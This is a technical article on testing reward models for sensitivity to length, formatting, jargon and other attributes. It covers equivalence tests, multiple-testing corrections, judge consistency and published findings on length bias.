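To express score differences in standard deviations, a tester has to choose which scores to compute the standard deviation from. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, divides by the standard deviation of all the candidates' scores for one prompt. A tester should compute the standard deviation from ordinary responses, not from the ladder. If only length varies in a ladder, dividing by the ladder's own standard deviation gives a bias of 0.01 points the same height as a bias of 1 point. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) divides by the range between each reward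 model's highest and lowest scores, which makes the unit depend on two extreme responses.

The share of the quality gap is the most informative of the four for comparing models. It expresses the effect of 100 extra words as a fraction of the effect of being right. Stretching the scale multiplies both effects by the same factor, so the fraction stays the same. However, the fraction depends on how bad the bad answers are, and it becomes unstable if the reward model can barely distinguish them from good ones. The tester should therefore recompute the gap in every bootstrap resample, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in both effects.

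### What choices reveal about size

Even a well-scaled curve is limited by the reward model's training data, because choices between two options can carry little information about the size of the difference between them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examined an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. (One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.) Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

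The figure of 0.0001 bits partly follows from the design. Each bar was the better one about equally often, so a vote for the left bar is no likelier when the difference is large than when it is small. Many votes on the same pair reveal more, since people agree more often when the difference is large. Xing's main argument is that even these votes mix two things together. In his model, the log-odds of a choice are

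log-odds = η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that a person would see after careful thought, β measures how well the person detects it, and η is a default preference for one option. (This β has nothing to do with the β in reinforcement learning.) Even if η is known, votes reveal only the product β · Δ. A nearly even vote may mean that two answers are almost equally good, or that one contains a serious mistake that few people notice. In the experiment with the bars, the estimated sensitivity ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants.

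Judging angles is simpler than judging written answers, so these numbers may not carry over to preference data. The argument about β does carry over, and it matters when a tester compares curves for two attributes. A reader notices at once that an answer is long, but finding a wrong date takes effort. If 100 extra words raise the score by 0.6 and a factual error lowers it by 0.6, we can't conclude that people care equally about both. The curves' heights still accurately measure the reward model's score differences, and those differences will affect training.

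### What common summaries hide

A straight line fitted to the invented curve has a slope of about +0.20 per 100 words, which hides the flattening, just as the fitted line hid the peak in the earlier three-prompt example. Fitting the line to the number of doublings instead of words gives a better summary, +0.47 per doubling, but this still hides how the actual gain per doubling shrinks from +0.9 to +0.6, +0.3 and +0.1.

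The rank correlation between length and mean score is exactly 1 because the score rises at every step. It would also be 1 if the total rise were only 0.001 points. A rank correlation can show that a curve keeps going in one direction, but not how far it rises or whether it flattens. Pooling raw scores from all the prompts before ranking would also reintroduce f(x), so the tester should calculate the correlation within each prompt and then average the results.

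Binned means are useful when versions miss their target lengths or when length varies continuously. But in the example, a bin from 100 to 400 words would combine effects ranging from zero to +0.9 and hide any sudden change within that range. If different prompts fill different bins, comparing the bins also doesn't cancel out differences between prompts, as subtracting within a prompt does.

Smooth curves such as splines work well when there are many noisy levels. With five levels, the curve between the points depends largely on the choice of spline, and a smooth curve turns a sharp limit at 200 words into a gentle slope. A monotone fit finds the closest curve that never falls. It reduces noise if the true score only rises, but it erases peaks. In the earlier example with the tax question and the poem, S(l) was 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, and a monotone fit gives 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. With few levels,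 the unsmoothed means and their band are the best main result, and a slope or fitted curve can be shown beside them.

### Judges that compare two responses

A reward model gives each version one score, so the score differences add up. The change from 50 to 100 words plus the change from 100 to 200 equals the change from 50 to 200. Choosing another reference level moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. These properties are not guaranteed when a language model compares two responses side by side and picks the better one.

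Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide a way to test this. They convert the judge's probability of preferring one response into a log-odds difference, using the formula applied earlier to human win rates, and use two comparisons to predict a third. Suppose a judge prefers 200 words to 100 with probability 0.65 and 400 words to 200 with probability 0.57. The differences are 0.62 and 0.28, which sum to 0.90, so the judge should prefer 400 words to 100 with probability 0.71. If the observed probability is 0.60, the difference is only 0.41, and the height of the curve at 400 words depends on whether 400 words is compared with 100 directly or through 200.

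This test has to use one prompt at a time. If each doubling of length adds 2 points to the score on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, the score differences add exactly on every prompt, but the average win rates are 69% for one doubling and 74% for two. In log-odds, those are 0.80 and 1.05, whereas two doublings would give 1.60 if the effects on the average added.

Xu and colleagues applied their test to answers from different language models on AlpacaEval. To reduce the effect of answer order, they showed the judge each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences contradicted one another outright on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23%.

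More recent judges rarely produce strict cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six newer models rank school texts and student essays, and found no such cycles, to within rounding. In 4% to 29% of triples, however, the judge treated A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but not A and C. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts such triples as inconsistent. Brocai and Becker argue that they can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. Neighboring levels of a response ladder are likely to produce this pattern. Recording the judge's probabilities instead of wins and ties removes much of the problem.

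Some disagreement between predicted and observed preferences is noise. Xing estimated how much, using Chatbot Arena's human votes on pairs of language models. He fitted one score to each of 32 models and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from those scores. He then measured, in both the real and simulated votes, how much of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, which no set of scores can reproduce. The cyclic share was 4.2% in the real votes and averaged 2.5% in the simulations, fewer than 1% of which reached 4.2%. So no single score per model fits these votes exactly, though the misfit is small and may come from pooling different voters and prompts. A tester can do the same with a ladder by having the judge compare all ten pairs of its five levels.

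If the misfit is large, the tester should report the pairwise results next to any fitted curve, because fitting can change the ranking. In an example from Xing, people prefer A to B and A to C with log-odds of ε each, and B to C with log-odds of 5ε, where ε is a small positive number. A wins both of its comparisons, but the best-fitting scores are about 3.3ε for B, 2.7ε for A and 0 for C. A reward model trained on such choices would still rank B first, even though its score differences would add up perfectly.

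### Testing many attributes at once

Each additional attribute tested adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. That makes 260 tests, of which about 13 would be significant at the 5% level by chance if no edit had any effect. Five of the edits change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors, a random username or a web link. The other five change the responses by lengthening them, adding Markdown formatting, swapping in synonyms, translating them, or both translating and formatting them.

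Their procedure starts from pairs with a known better response. The reward model's confidence M is its Bradley-Terry probability for the right choice, and M′ is its confidence after the edit. For each pair, they calculate the drop M − M′. If the edit makes no difference, a drop of 0.1 should be as likely as a rise of 0.1. They therefore flip the signs of the drops at random B times and count how often, c, the result is at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is

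p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

The effect size is the paired Cohen's d, which is the mean drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A reward model fails if p is below the significance level and d is above a margin the user chooses.

The same test can be applied to a single level of a sensitivity curve by replacing the drop in confidence with D_i(l). In the invented example, d at 200 words is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. d measures how consistent an effect is across prompts, not how large it is, so a reward model that added almost exactly 0.01 points to every longer response would have a very large d.

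Zang and colleagues chose random sign flips over an ordinary t-test because the drops often did not follow a normal distribution. With a hundred or more prompts, the two methods should give nearly the same result for an average unless a few extreme differences dominate it. But sign flipping assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no effect. A lopsided distribution can violate this assumption even if its mean is zero.

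On the chat portion of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, 21 of the 26 models counted as failing. Translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 models and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20, but lengthening the responses did so in only 4. The models were much steadier on maths and code than on chat and safety.

These models may still have a length bias despite the low number for length, because Zang and colleagues edit both responses in each pair. If a reward model adds half a point for extra length, both responses gain half a point and the confidence stays the same. *Reward Auditor* measures whether an edit makes it harder for the model to distinguish good responses from bad ones. A sensitivity curve would detect the half point because it compares the short version of a response with its own long version.

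That property seems to matter in training. Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low risk on their test and five with high risk, and used each to train one language model on clean data and another on edited data. GPT-5 compared the two language models. The higher the reward model's risk, the less often the language model trained on edited data won (rank correlation −0.88). The exact figure deserves little weight, because ten models are few and choosing them from the two ends of the range tends to strengthen a correlation.

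Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. The standard version sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most α · k/L, and flags the first k results. Suppose five attributes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. With α = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three attributes. Bonferroni would flag only the first, and testing each one separately at 5% would flag four. Zang and colleagues divide each limit by the estimated probability that the edit has no effect, which makes it easier to flag results in a group where real effects are common.

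A sensitivity curve has several levels but should contribute only one p-value to this list. The tester can divide the mean at each level by its standard error and keep the largest absolute value, as in the sup-t band. For comparison, the tester recalculates this value after each round of sign flips, flipping all of a prompt's differences together to preserve the correlation between levels. This combination goes beyond the published procedure. It lets a tester with curves for length, tone and formatting apply Benjamini-Hochberg to three p-values instead of one for every point on every curve.

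## Judging whether the measured shape is right

An effect can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, ran more than 11,000 paired trials and notes that with this many, even a trivial effect gives an interval that excludes chance. With only 20 prompts, a serious bias can be indistinguishable from noise. The tester therefore needs a decision rule for each expected shape, with three possible outcomes: the curve has the shape, it doesn't, or the data are inconclusive.

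### Flat curves

Failing to find an effect doesn't show that a curve is flat. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of two small groups whose heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Even if we treat differences of up to 3 beats per minute as negligible, these data can't rule out a larger one.

The remedy is an equivalence test, usually run as two one-sided tests (TOST). The null hypothesis of one test is that the true effect is τ or above, and that of the other is that it is −τ or below. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −τ and τ.

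The simplest rule is that a curve passes if its whole sup-t band lies within the tolerance. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because ordinary 90% intervals at each level are enough. If the true curve leaves the tolerance at some level, it can pass only if the interval there misses the true value, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, the tester needs the band to conclude that a curve is not flat, because every extra level is another chance of a false alarm. The curve fails if the band lies wholly outside the tolerance at any level. If it neither passes nor fails, the result is inconclusive.

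Suppose that the extra words in the invented length curve are padding, so the curve should be flat. Suppose also that correct answers score 1.5 points above otherwise identical answers with one false statement. (The 2.4-point gap used earlier would then be for answers with worse mistakes.) The tester has set the tolerance at 10% of the 1.5-point gap, or 0.15 points. At 200 words the band runs from 0.37 to 0.83, which is entirely above the tolerance, so the curve fails.

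However, the same 144 prompts could never have shown that a curve is flat. With a standard error of 0.1, the 90% interval extends 0.16 points either side of the mean, which is too wide even if the mean is exactly zero. If the true effect is zero and the differences have a standard deviation s, an 80% chance of passing at one level takes about

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) · s / τ)²

prompts. With s = 1.2 and τ = 0.15, that is about 550.

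### Setting the tolerance

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the equivalence bounds in advance from the smallest effect of interest. One way to choose that effect is to compare it with an effect whose importance is already clear. Tomek and colleagues describe a drug that halves a muscle's force. If a pH drop of about 0.3 units is needed to weaken the muscle that much, a study can treat changes within 0.1 as too small to explain the weakness. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats differences of less than 5 percentage points between models in the same group as negligible, because that group differs from another by 30 to 48 points. Setting the bounds at 10% of the score gap between correct and incorrect answers follows the same reasoning.

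Another option is to compare score differences with the spread of ordinary scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a yardstick of 3 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

No calculation shows that 10% is the right share, and choosing a different share can change the conclusion. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares ways of building language models, 5 of 10 pairs of models counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all 10 did with a margin of 0.03. It is sensible to also report results for a stricter and a looser tolerance.

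A developer who will train on the scores may need a much smaller tolerance. With β = 0.05, a score lead of 0.15 for the padded answer multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20, if training reaches its optimum. To keep that factor below 2, the tolerance would have to be β · ln 2, or about 0.035, and the test would need about 10,000 prompts instead of 550. Meeting a tolerance of 0.15 therefore shows that correctness affects the score far more than padding does, but it doesn't ensure that training won't favor padded answers.

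If the tester estimates the gap from the same prompts as the curve, the tolerance is also uncertain. To account for this, the tester can use each prompt's own gap, g_i, and check that the average of D_i(l) − 0.1 · g_i is clearly below zero and the average of D_i(l) + 0.1 · g_i is clearly above zero.

A tester who has not recorded a tolerance can still report the smallest one the curve would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does for its own measure. At 200 words in the example, this tolerance is 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.1, or about 0.76. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin taken from the data only rules out effects larger than the margin. It does not show that effects within the margin are negligible.

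### The exchange rate between padding and correctness

Dividing the curve by the quality gap shows how much padding raises the score compared with correctness. In the example, the ratio is 40% at 200 words, 60% at 400 and 67% at 800, so padding an answer from 100 words to 800 raises its score two thirds as much as making it correct. If padding helps wrong answers as much as right ones, a wrong answer of 800 words scores only 0.5 points below a correct one of 100 words, and the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the correct answer drops from 82% to 62%. If this difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the padded wrong answer scores higher on about a third of them.

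In a real example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model with 8 billion parameters gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. That increase of 0.19 was 19 times the difference between the correct and wrong sentences. The ratio is very unstable because its denominator is only 0.01, but the longer wrong answer did score higher than the correct one.

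In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters and tested it on a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The model preferred the correct answer in 87.6% of cases when that answer had the richer style, in 70.6% when the styles matched, and in 42.4% when the wrong answer had the richer style. In log-odds, correctness adds about 0.88 and the richer style about 1.13, or roughly 130% as much. This estimate is crude because it assumes that score differences are equally spread out in all three groups, and because the richer styles also contain more detail, which may deserve some credit.

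### Rising and falling curves

For a curve that should fall, such as one for factual errors, finding that the levels differ is not enough. *Linear Mixed Effects Models under Inequality Constraints with Applications* notes that the standard test of differences shows only that at least one group is unlike the others. Trend tests check for an ordered pattern and need less data to find one. But in *Using the Bernoulli trial approaches for detecting ordered alternatives*, Chang, Chin and colleagues (2013) found in simulations that such tests often detect an ordered trend where none exists.

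Suppose that one, two and four false statements lower the score by 1.5, 1.9 and 1.8 points. A trend test would almost certainly detect a fall, although the score does not drop between two errors and four. Testing each step between neighbouring levels is safer. The curve passes only if the 90% interval for the mean change lies below zero at every step and the interval for the total change lies below −m. If the standard error of the last step is 0.1, its interval runs from −0.06 to +0.26, so the curve does not pass.

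Testers who only need to rule out reversals can instead require that no step rises by more than τ. The last step above would remain undecided, because 0.26 is more than 0.15. For a curve that should rise and then level off, testers apply the step test up to the level l* named in the plan and the equivalence test beyond it.

### Peaks and steps

A common way to look for a peak is to fit a quadratic, a curve that must turn somewhere, and test whether its squared term is significant. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, shows that in some realistic conditions this test can report a turning point in 100% of simulations where the true relation is a logarithm, which rises ever more slowly but never falls.

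Length curves often have this form. In the invented curve, the mean score rises at every step up to 800 words, but a quadratic fitted with the levels spaced by doublings peaks at about 660 words and then declines.

Simonsohn's test fits one straight line to the low values of the attribute and another to the high values. It reports a peak only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are significant. The lines need not meet, because each one only estimates the average slope on its side. The procedure places the break between them to give the test of the weaker line more statistical power. Simonsohn added standard errors that allow for unequal noise after a reader found a case with a false-positive rate of about 20%.

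The test suits responses whose length varies continuously. On a ladder with five levels, the tester can check directly that the score rises at each step up to the expected peak and falls at each step after it. If the plan gives only a range for the peak, the tester can form a confidence set for the best level. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) does this by testing each option against the rest and keeping those the data can't rule out. For a prompt that asks for about 200 words, the curve passes if only levels close to 200 remain in the set.

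Checking for a step takes two tests, one that the curve is flat up to the limit and one that it drops just above it. For the second test, the interval for the change in score must lie below −m.

### Oversensitivity

The flatness test concerns an average over prompts. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, apply a tolerance to single pairs instead. A reward model is oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. With u for the true quality of a response and ε for the tolerance, they define

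discriminative ability = P(R(x,A) > R(x,B) + ε, given u(A) > u(B))

specificity = 1 − P(|R(x,A) − R(x,B)| > ε, given u(A) = u(B))

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still be highly oversensitive. Suppose right answers get a fixed score bonus over wrong ones, and each score also contains an irrelevant component, spread evenly over a range as wide as the bonus. Every right answer still scores above every wrong one. But if ε is expressed as a fraction of the bonus, specificity is only ε(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 19%, so 81% of equally good pairs have scores that differ by more than a tenth of the bonus.

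One test prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3. It scored Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3, slightly below Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8.

For a larger test, they used the part of RewardBench 2 in which several answers are equally good. They normalised the scores within each prompt and set the tolerance to 0.10, which is 10% of the spread in scores among that prompt's responses.

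| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Both after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% and 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% and 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% and 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% and 56.0% |

All four models separated good answers from bad ones, but gave clearly different scores to more than half of the equally good pairs. The last column shows the effect of a repair by Viswanathan and colleagues, who score each response several times with small random parts of the network switched off, group responses whose scores are probably equivalent, and replace the scores with the ranks of the groups. They then trained language models on both kinds of scores. The models trained on grouped scores did better than those trained on raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and about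 equally well in the other 14.

The value 0.10 was chosen because it gave the raw models their best results in most settings, so it does not reflect a judgement about which differences matter. Equally good answers can also differ in many ways, and a low specificity does not show which attribute is responsible. A response ladder can identify it if the tester looks beyond the average.

### Opposite effects behind a flat average

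Suppose padding raises the score by 1 point on half of 144 prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other half. The mean change is zero. The standard deviation is about 1 and the standard error about 0.083, so the 90% interval runs from −0.14 to +0.14. The curve passes the flatness test with a tolerance of 0.15, although padding changes the score by almost seven times the tolerance on every prompt.

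The tester should therefore run the flatness test separately for each prompt type in the plan. If one half of the prompts are short factual questions and the other half are tutorials, each group clearly fails the test. If the tester thinks of a type only after seeing the curve, it should be tested on new prompts, because anyone can find a way to divide 144 prompts into groups with opposite averages. Smaller groups also have wider intervals, so a tester who wants a verdict for every type needs more prompts.

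The plan may not divide the prompts in the way that matters, so the report should also give the standard deviation of the differences and the share of prompts on which they exceed τ. That share is Viswanathan and colleagues' oversensitivity measure, applied to a ladder.

The share of score differences larger than τ needs a baseline, however, because random variation in the rewriting also produces differences. In the earlier breakdown of the example's variance, this variation contributed 0.48. If the differences follow a normal distribution, that alone would push about 83% of them past 0.15. The reward model would still be oversensitive, but to wording, not length. To tell these apart, the tester can write two versions at the *same* length level for each prompt, measure how often their scores differ by more than τ, and count only the excess over that rate as evidence about length.

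### Comparing the model's choices with people's

Where the expected curve rests on human choices, the tester can compare the model's choices with people's on the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind. They ran four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, on their pairs of exaggerated and plain versions. The standard was the majority of three human votes on each of 100 pairs per attribute. They report two rates:

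- skew, the share of pairs in which the exaggerated version wins
- miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model's choice conflicts with the human majority

| Attribute | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Flattery | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | At least 26% |
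| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

The length figure is a lower bound, since two skews 26 points apart imply at least that much conflict. Across the five attributes, the models contradicted the majority in an average of 39.4% of cases.

The distance of a model's preference rate from 50% doesn't show a fault unless it is compared with the human rate. The models' skew was largest for lists, which they chose nine times out of ten, but people did the same, so a correct curve for this attribute should rise. The skew was much smaller for vagueness, yet there the models went against the human majority more than half the time.

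Low miscalibration can also make a model look better than it is. Two judges who each independently picked the list 89.5% of the time would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The observed disagreement of 12.6% is lower, but not by much. Most of the agreement comes from a shared preference for lists, and it is little evidence of whether the models can detect when a list is out of place.

Flattery is a real example of the reverse problem, in which an average hides conflicts. The model and the majority choose the flattering version at nearly the same overall rate, but they disagree on four pairs in ten. Three language models acting as judges didn't match the majority even on average, choosing the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

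In the paper's sample pair for vagueness, the vague answer is organized under short headings, such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one is ordinary prose. If other pairs look like this, part of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. Also, because the questions required expertise, the votes on vagueness came from three of the paper's own researchers, who were not ideal judges because they knew the purpose of the study.

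Human majorities are noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so their agreement rate can't fall below 67%. It was 71.9% for length and 85.7% for vagueness, which implies that votes were unanimous on about 16% and 57% of the pairs. Three people voting at random would be unanimous on 25%. Many majority verdicts on length could easily have gone the other way with different voters, so the human skew of 33.7% is more trustworthy than any count of conflicts on individual pairs.

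### When people share the bias

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises evidence that raters overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the answers to clinical cases that won pairwise comparisons were longer, and winning was negatively associated with the criteria most important for safety. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluated information with AI advice presented in different ways. The presentation they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the one that improved it most ranked only in the middle for preference.

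The evidence on length is harder to interpret. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two answers was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and people picked it 66.9% of the time. They picked it about as often when the difference was under 337 words (64.0%) as when it was between 337 and 595 (67.1%). After a further test that reversed which answer was longer, *JudgmentBench* concluded that judges may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is, but noted that the longer answers may contain more useful analysis.

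Controlled pairs can show whether people prefer an attribute itself or other qualities that tend to accompany it. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When other people compared answers built to differ mainly in jargon, they chose the one with jargon 20.9% of the time. Much of the apparent preference for jargon in the training data therefore probably came from whatever else those answers contained. The same may be true of length, since people rejected the longer version in about two thirds of the controlled pairs.

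Human choices on controlled pairs are a reasonable standard for qualities that readers can judge from the text, such as whether a list suits the question. They are a weak standard for accuracy and safety, because readers can miss errors in a pleasant answer. For those attributes, the tester should use experts who check the facts, or fall back on logic and the specification. If a reward model matches a human preference that conflicts with the specification, it has learned its training data well, but its sensitivity curve has the wrong shape.

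### From the shape to the next check

| Observed shape | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Interval partly inside and partly outside the tolerance | Too few prompts | Add prompts; don't widen the tolerance |
| Flat on average, with a wide spread | Opposite effects on different prompts, or noise from rewriting | Compare two versions at the same level, then split by prompt type |
| Flat even for factual errors | An insensitive reward model, or the wrong input format | Score a few obviously good and bad answers |
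| Rising, where it should be flat | Length bias, added facts or tidier wording | Compare the claims, and remove the padding by rule |
| Falling, where it should be flat | Awkward padding, or training that overcorrected for length, as in *One Bias After Another* | Have readers rate the fluency of each level |
| Rising, then dipping at the longest level | Real dislike of very long answers, lost coherence, or lengths beyond the training data | Test the last step separately, and read the longest versions |
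| A jump at a single level | A length limit, text cut off at the model's input limit, or a faulty batch of rewrites | Add levels on both sides of the jump, and write that level again |
| Falling with the first error, then flat | The reward model detects that something is wrong but not how much | Vary the seriousness and position of the errors |

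## What measurements of real reward models have found

Cai, Zhu and colleagues came close to measuring a full sensitivity curve for length in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They trained reward models from six language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on human rankings of answers in OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They then rewrote each preferred answer at three lengths, keeping the meaning the same, and plotted the scores.

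In the plots, scores from the ordinary reward models rose with length, as did scores from LIFT-plus, which adds training examples with a word limit in the prompt. ODIN's scores rose and fell. Scores from Rc-RM, the model that Cai and colleagues propose, stayed almost flat.

All three versions are rewrites, so the curve avoids the error that comes from comparing an untouched original with a tidied copy. But the levels are only "shorter", "middle" and "longer", so the curve can't show an effect per 100 words. The scores are also in raw units, so a flatter line could mean less bias or just a smaller scale. For another test set, Cai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to lengthen answers by adding "relevant details or elaborations". If they lengthened these answers in the same way, some of the rise in score may reflect better answers.

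The other test set helps with the question of scale by showing that Rc-RM's line is not flat simply because the model is insensitive to all differences between answers. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o wrote two new pairs with the same meanings, one in which the worse answer is longer and one in which it is shorter. A rule that always picks the longer answer gets exactly 50% of these right. The ordinary models got 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and Rc-RM 70% to 73%. Twenty volunteers each judged ten of these pairs and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time.

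Rc-RM's advantage depends on the training data. With OpenAssistant data, it beat the ordinary model by 11 to 17 percentage points on the three instruction-tuned starting models. With Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the gain was 3 to 6 points.

### Removing or swapping the prompt

Cai and colleagues also scored the original pairs of answers after replacing every prompt with the words "empty prompt", and again after giving each pair a prompt from a different conversation. The ordinary models scored the human-preferred answer higher in 58% to 65% of pairs with the empty prompt and 56% to 64% with the wrong one, compared with 56% to 64% with the right one. Their accuracy should have been much lower without the right prompt. In 85% to 92% of pairs, the answer that scored higher with the right prompt still scored higher after the change.

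The prompt evidently had little influence on these models' choices. That alone doesn't show that they relied on length instead, because a careful, fluent answer can look better than a careless one even to someone who hasn't seen the question. Sorting the pairs by difference in length gives better evidence. When the answer people preferred was longer by the widest margin, three of the models agreed with them 88% to 96% of the time. When it was shorter by the widest margin, the same models agreed only 9% to 18% of the time.

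These are weak models, though. Three of the six ordinary models did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer, which would be right on 59.8% of the test pairs. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 368 pairs, which would leave only about 2,300 for training. A reward model trained on so little data may rely on length more than one trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

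### Word limits in the prompt

A padding ladder should give a flat curve when the prompt says nothing about length. If the prompt asks for at most 200 words, the score should drop just above 200, because longer versions break that rule. If it asks for at least 200 words, the score should instead rise at 200. A correct reward model should therefore produce different curves for the same responses when only the length instruction in the prompt changes.

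Cai and colleagues tested whether reward models follow length limits, using two versions of an answer and a limit that falls between their lengths, so that only one version complies. The ordinary models chose the compliant version 49% to 53% of the time, which shows that the limit had almost no effect on their choices. They could still have a strong length bias, because the test appears to mix upper and lower limits, in which case a model that always prefers the longer version would also score about 50%.

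LIFT-plus chose correctly 84% to 95% of the time, and Rc-RM 85% to 93%. LIFT-plus passes the test for a step, but it fails the test for flatness because its curve also rose when there was no limit. A tester has to run both tests, since the step test alone would miss this failure.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues kept the responses the same, varied the length limit in the prompt across eight levels, and described the ideal shape of the resulting curve. They used pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and measured its score lead over the longer one. In the invented example below, the preferred answer has 60 words and leads by 2 points for quality, the other has 120 words, and breaking the limit lowers a response's score by 3 points.

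| Limit in the prompt | Which answers comply | Correct lead of the 60-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or 50 words | Neither | 2 |
| 60, 80 or 100 words | Only the 60-word answer | 5 |
| 120, 130 or 140 words | Both | 2 |

With both LIFT-plus and Rc-RM, the lead grew and then shrank as the limit rose, but only Rc-RM's lead returned to its starting value. With LIFT-plus, the presence of even a generous limit still changed how the two answers compared. The ideal shape assumes a fixed penalty for breaking the limit. A model that penalizes a larger excess more heavily would already show a bigger lead at 40 words, which would also be reasonable.

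Rc-RM learns from comparisons in which the response stays the same and the prompt changes. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the training data include two extra comparisons:

R(x, A) > R(x + a limit that A breaks, A)

R(x + a limit that B meets, B) > R(x, B)

The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to both kinds of comparison, alongside the original pairs. The new comparisons are between different prompts, so a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. With only the first kind, a model can therefore take a shortcut and lower the score of every prompt that contains a limit, whatever the response. Cai and colleagues observed this behavior, with scores falling when a limit was added even if the response met it. When they left out either kind of comparison, accuracy on the length instructions fell to between 33% and 46%. With both kinds, prompts with a limit win half of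 the comparisons and lose the other half, so lowering all their scores no longer helps.

### Models that penalize longer answers

*One Bias After Another* tested five public reward models on school maths problems. Each problem comes with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer about as long as the concise one. The test requires a model to choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The table also gives two correlations between score and length. The pooled correlation ranks responses to many prompts together, while the other compares 64 responses to the same prompt and averages the results over prompts.

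| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose | Pooled correlation | Correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 |

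DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the well-known length bias. It doesn't reliably score correct answers above incorrect ones of the same length, so its 83.7% comes from favoring the longer answer. If the correct answers in a maths benchmark happened to be longer, DeBERTa would appear to score maths well.

The four newer models err in the other direction. The Allen Institute's model loses 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer is verbose, which leaves it only slightly better than guessing. Yet the pooled correlation between its scores and length is clearly positive. Anyone who looked only at that correlation would try to reduce the model's preference for long answers and make this error worse.

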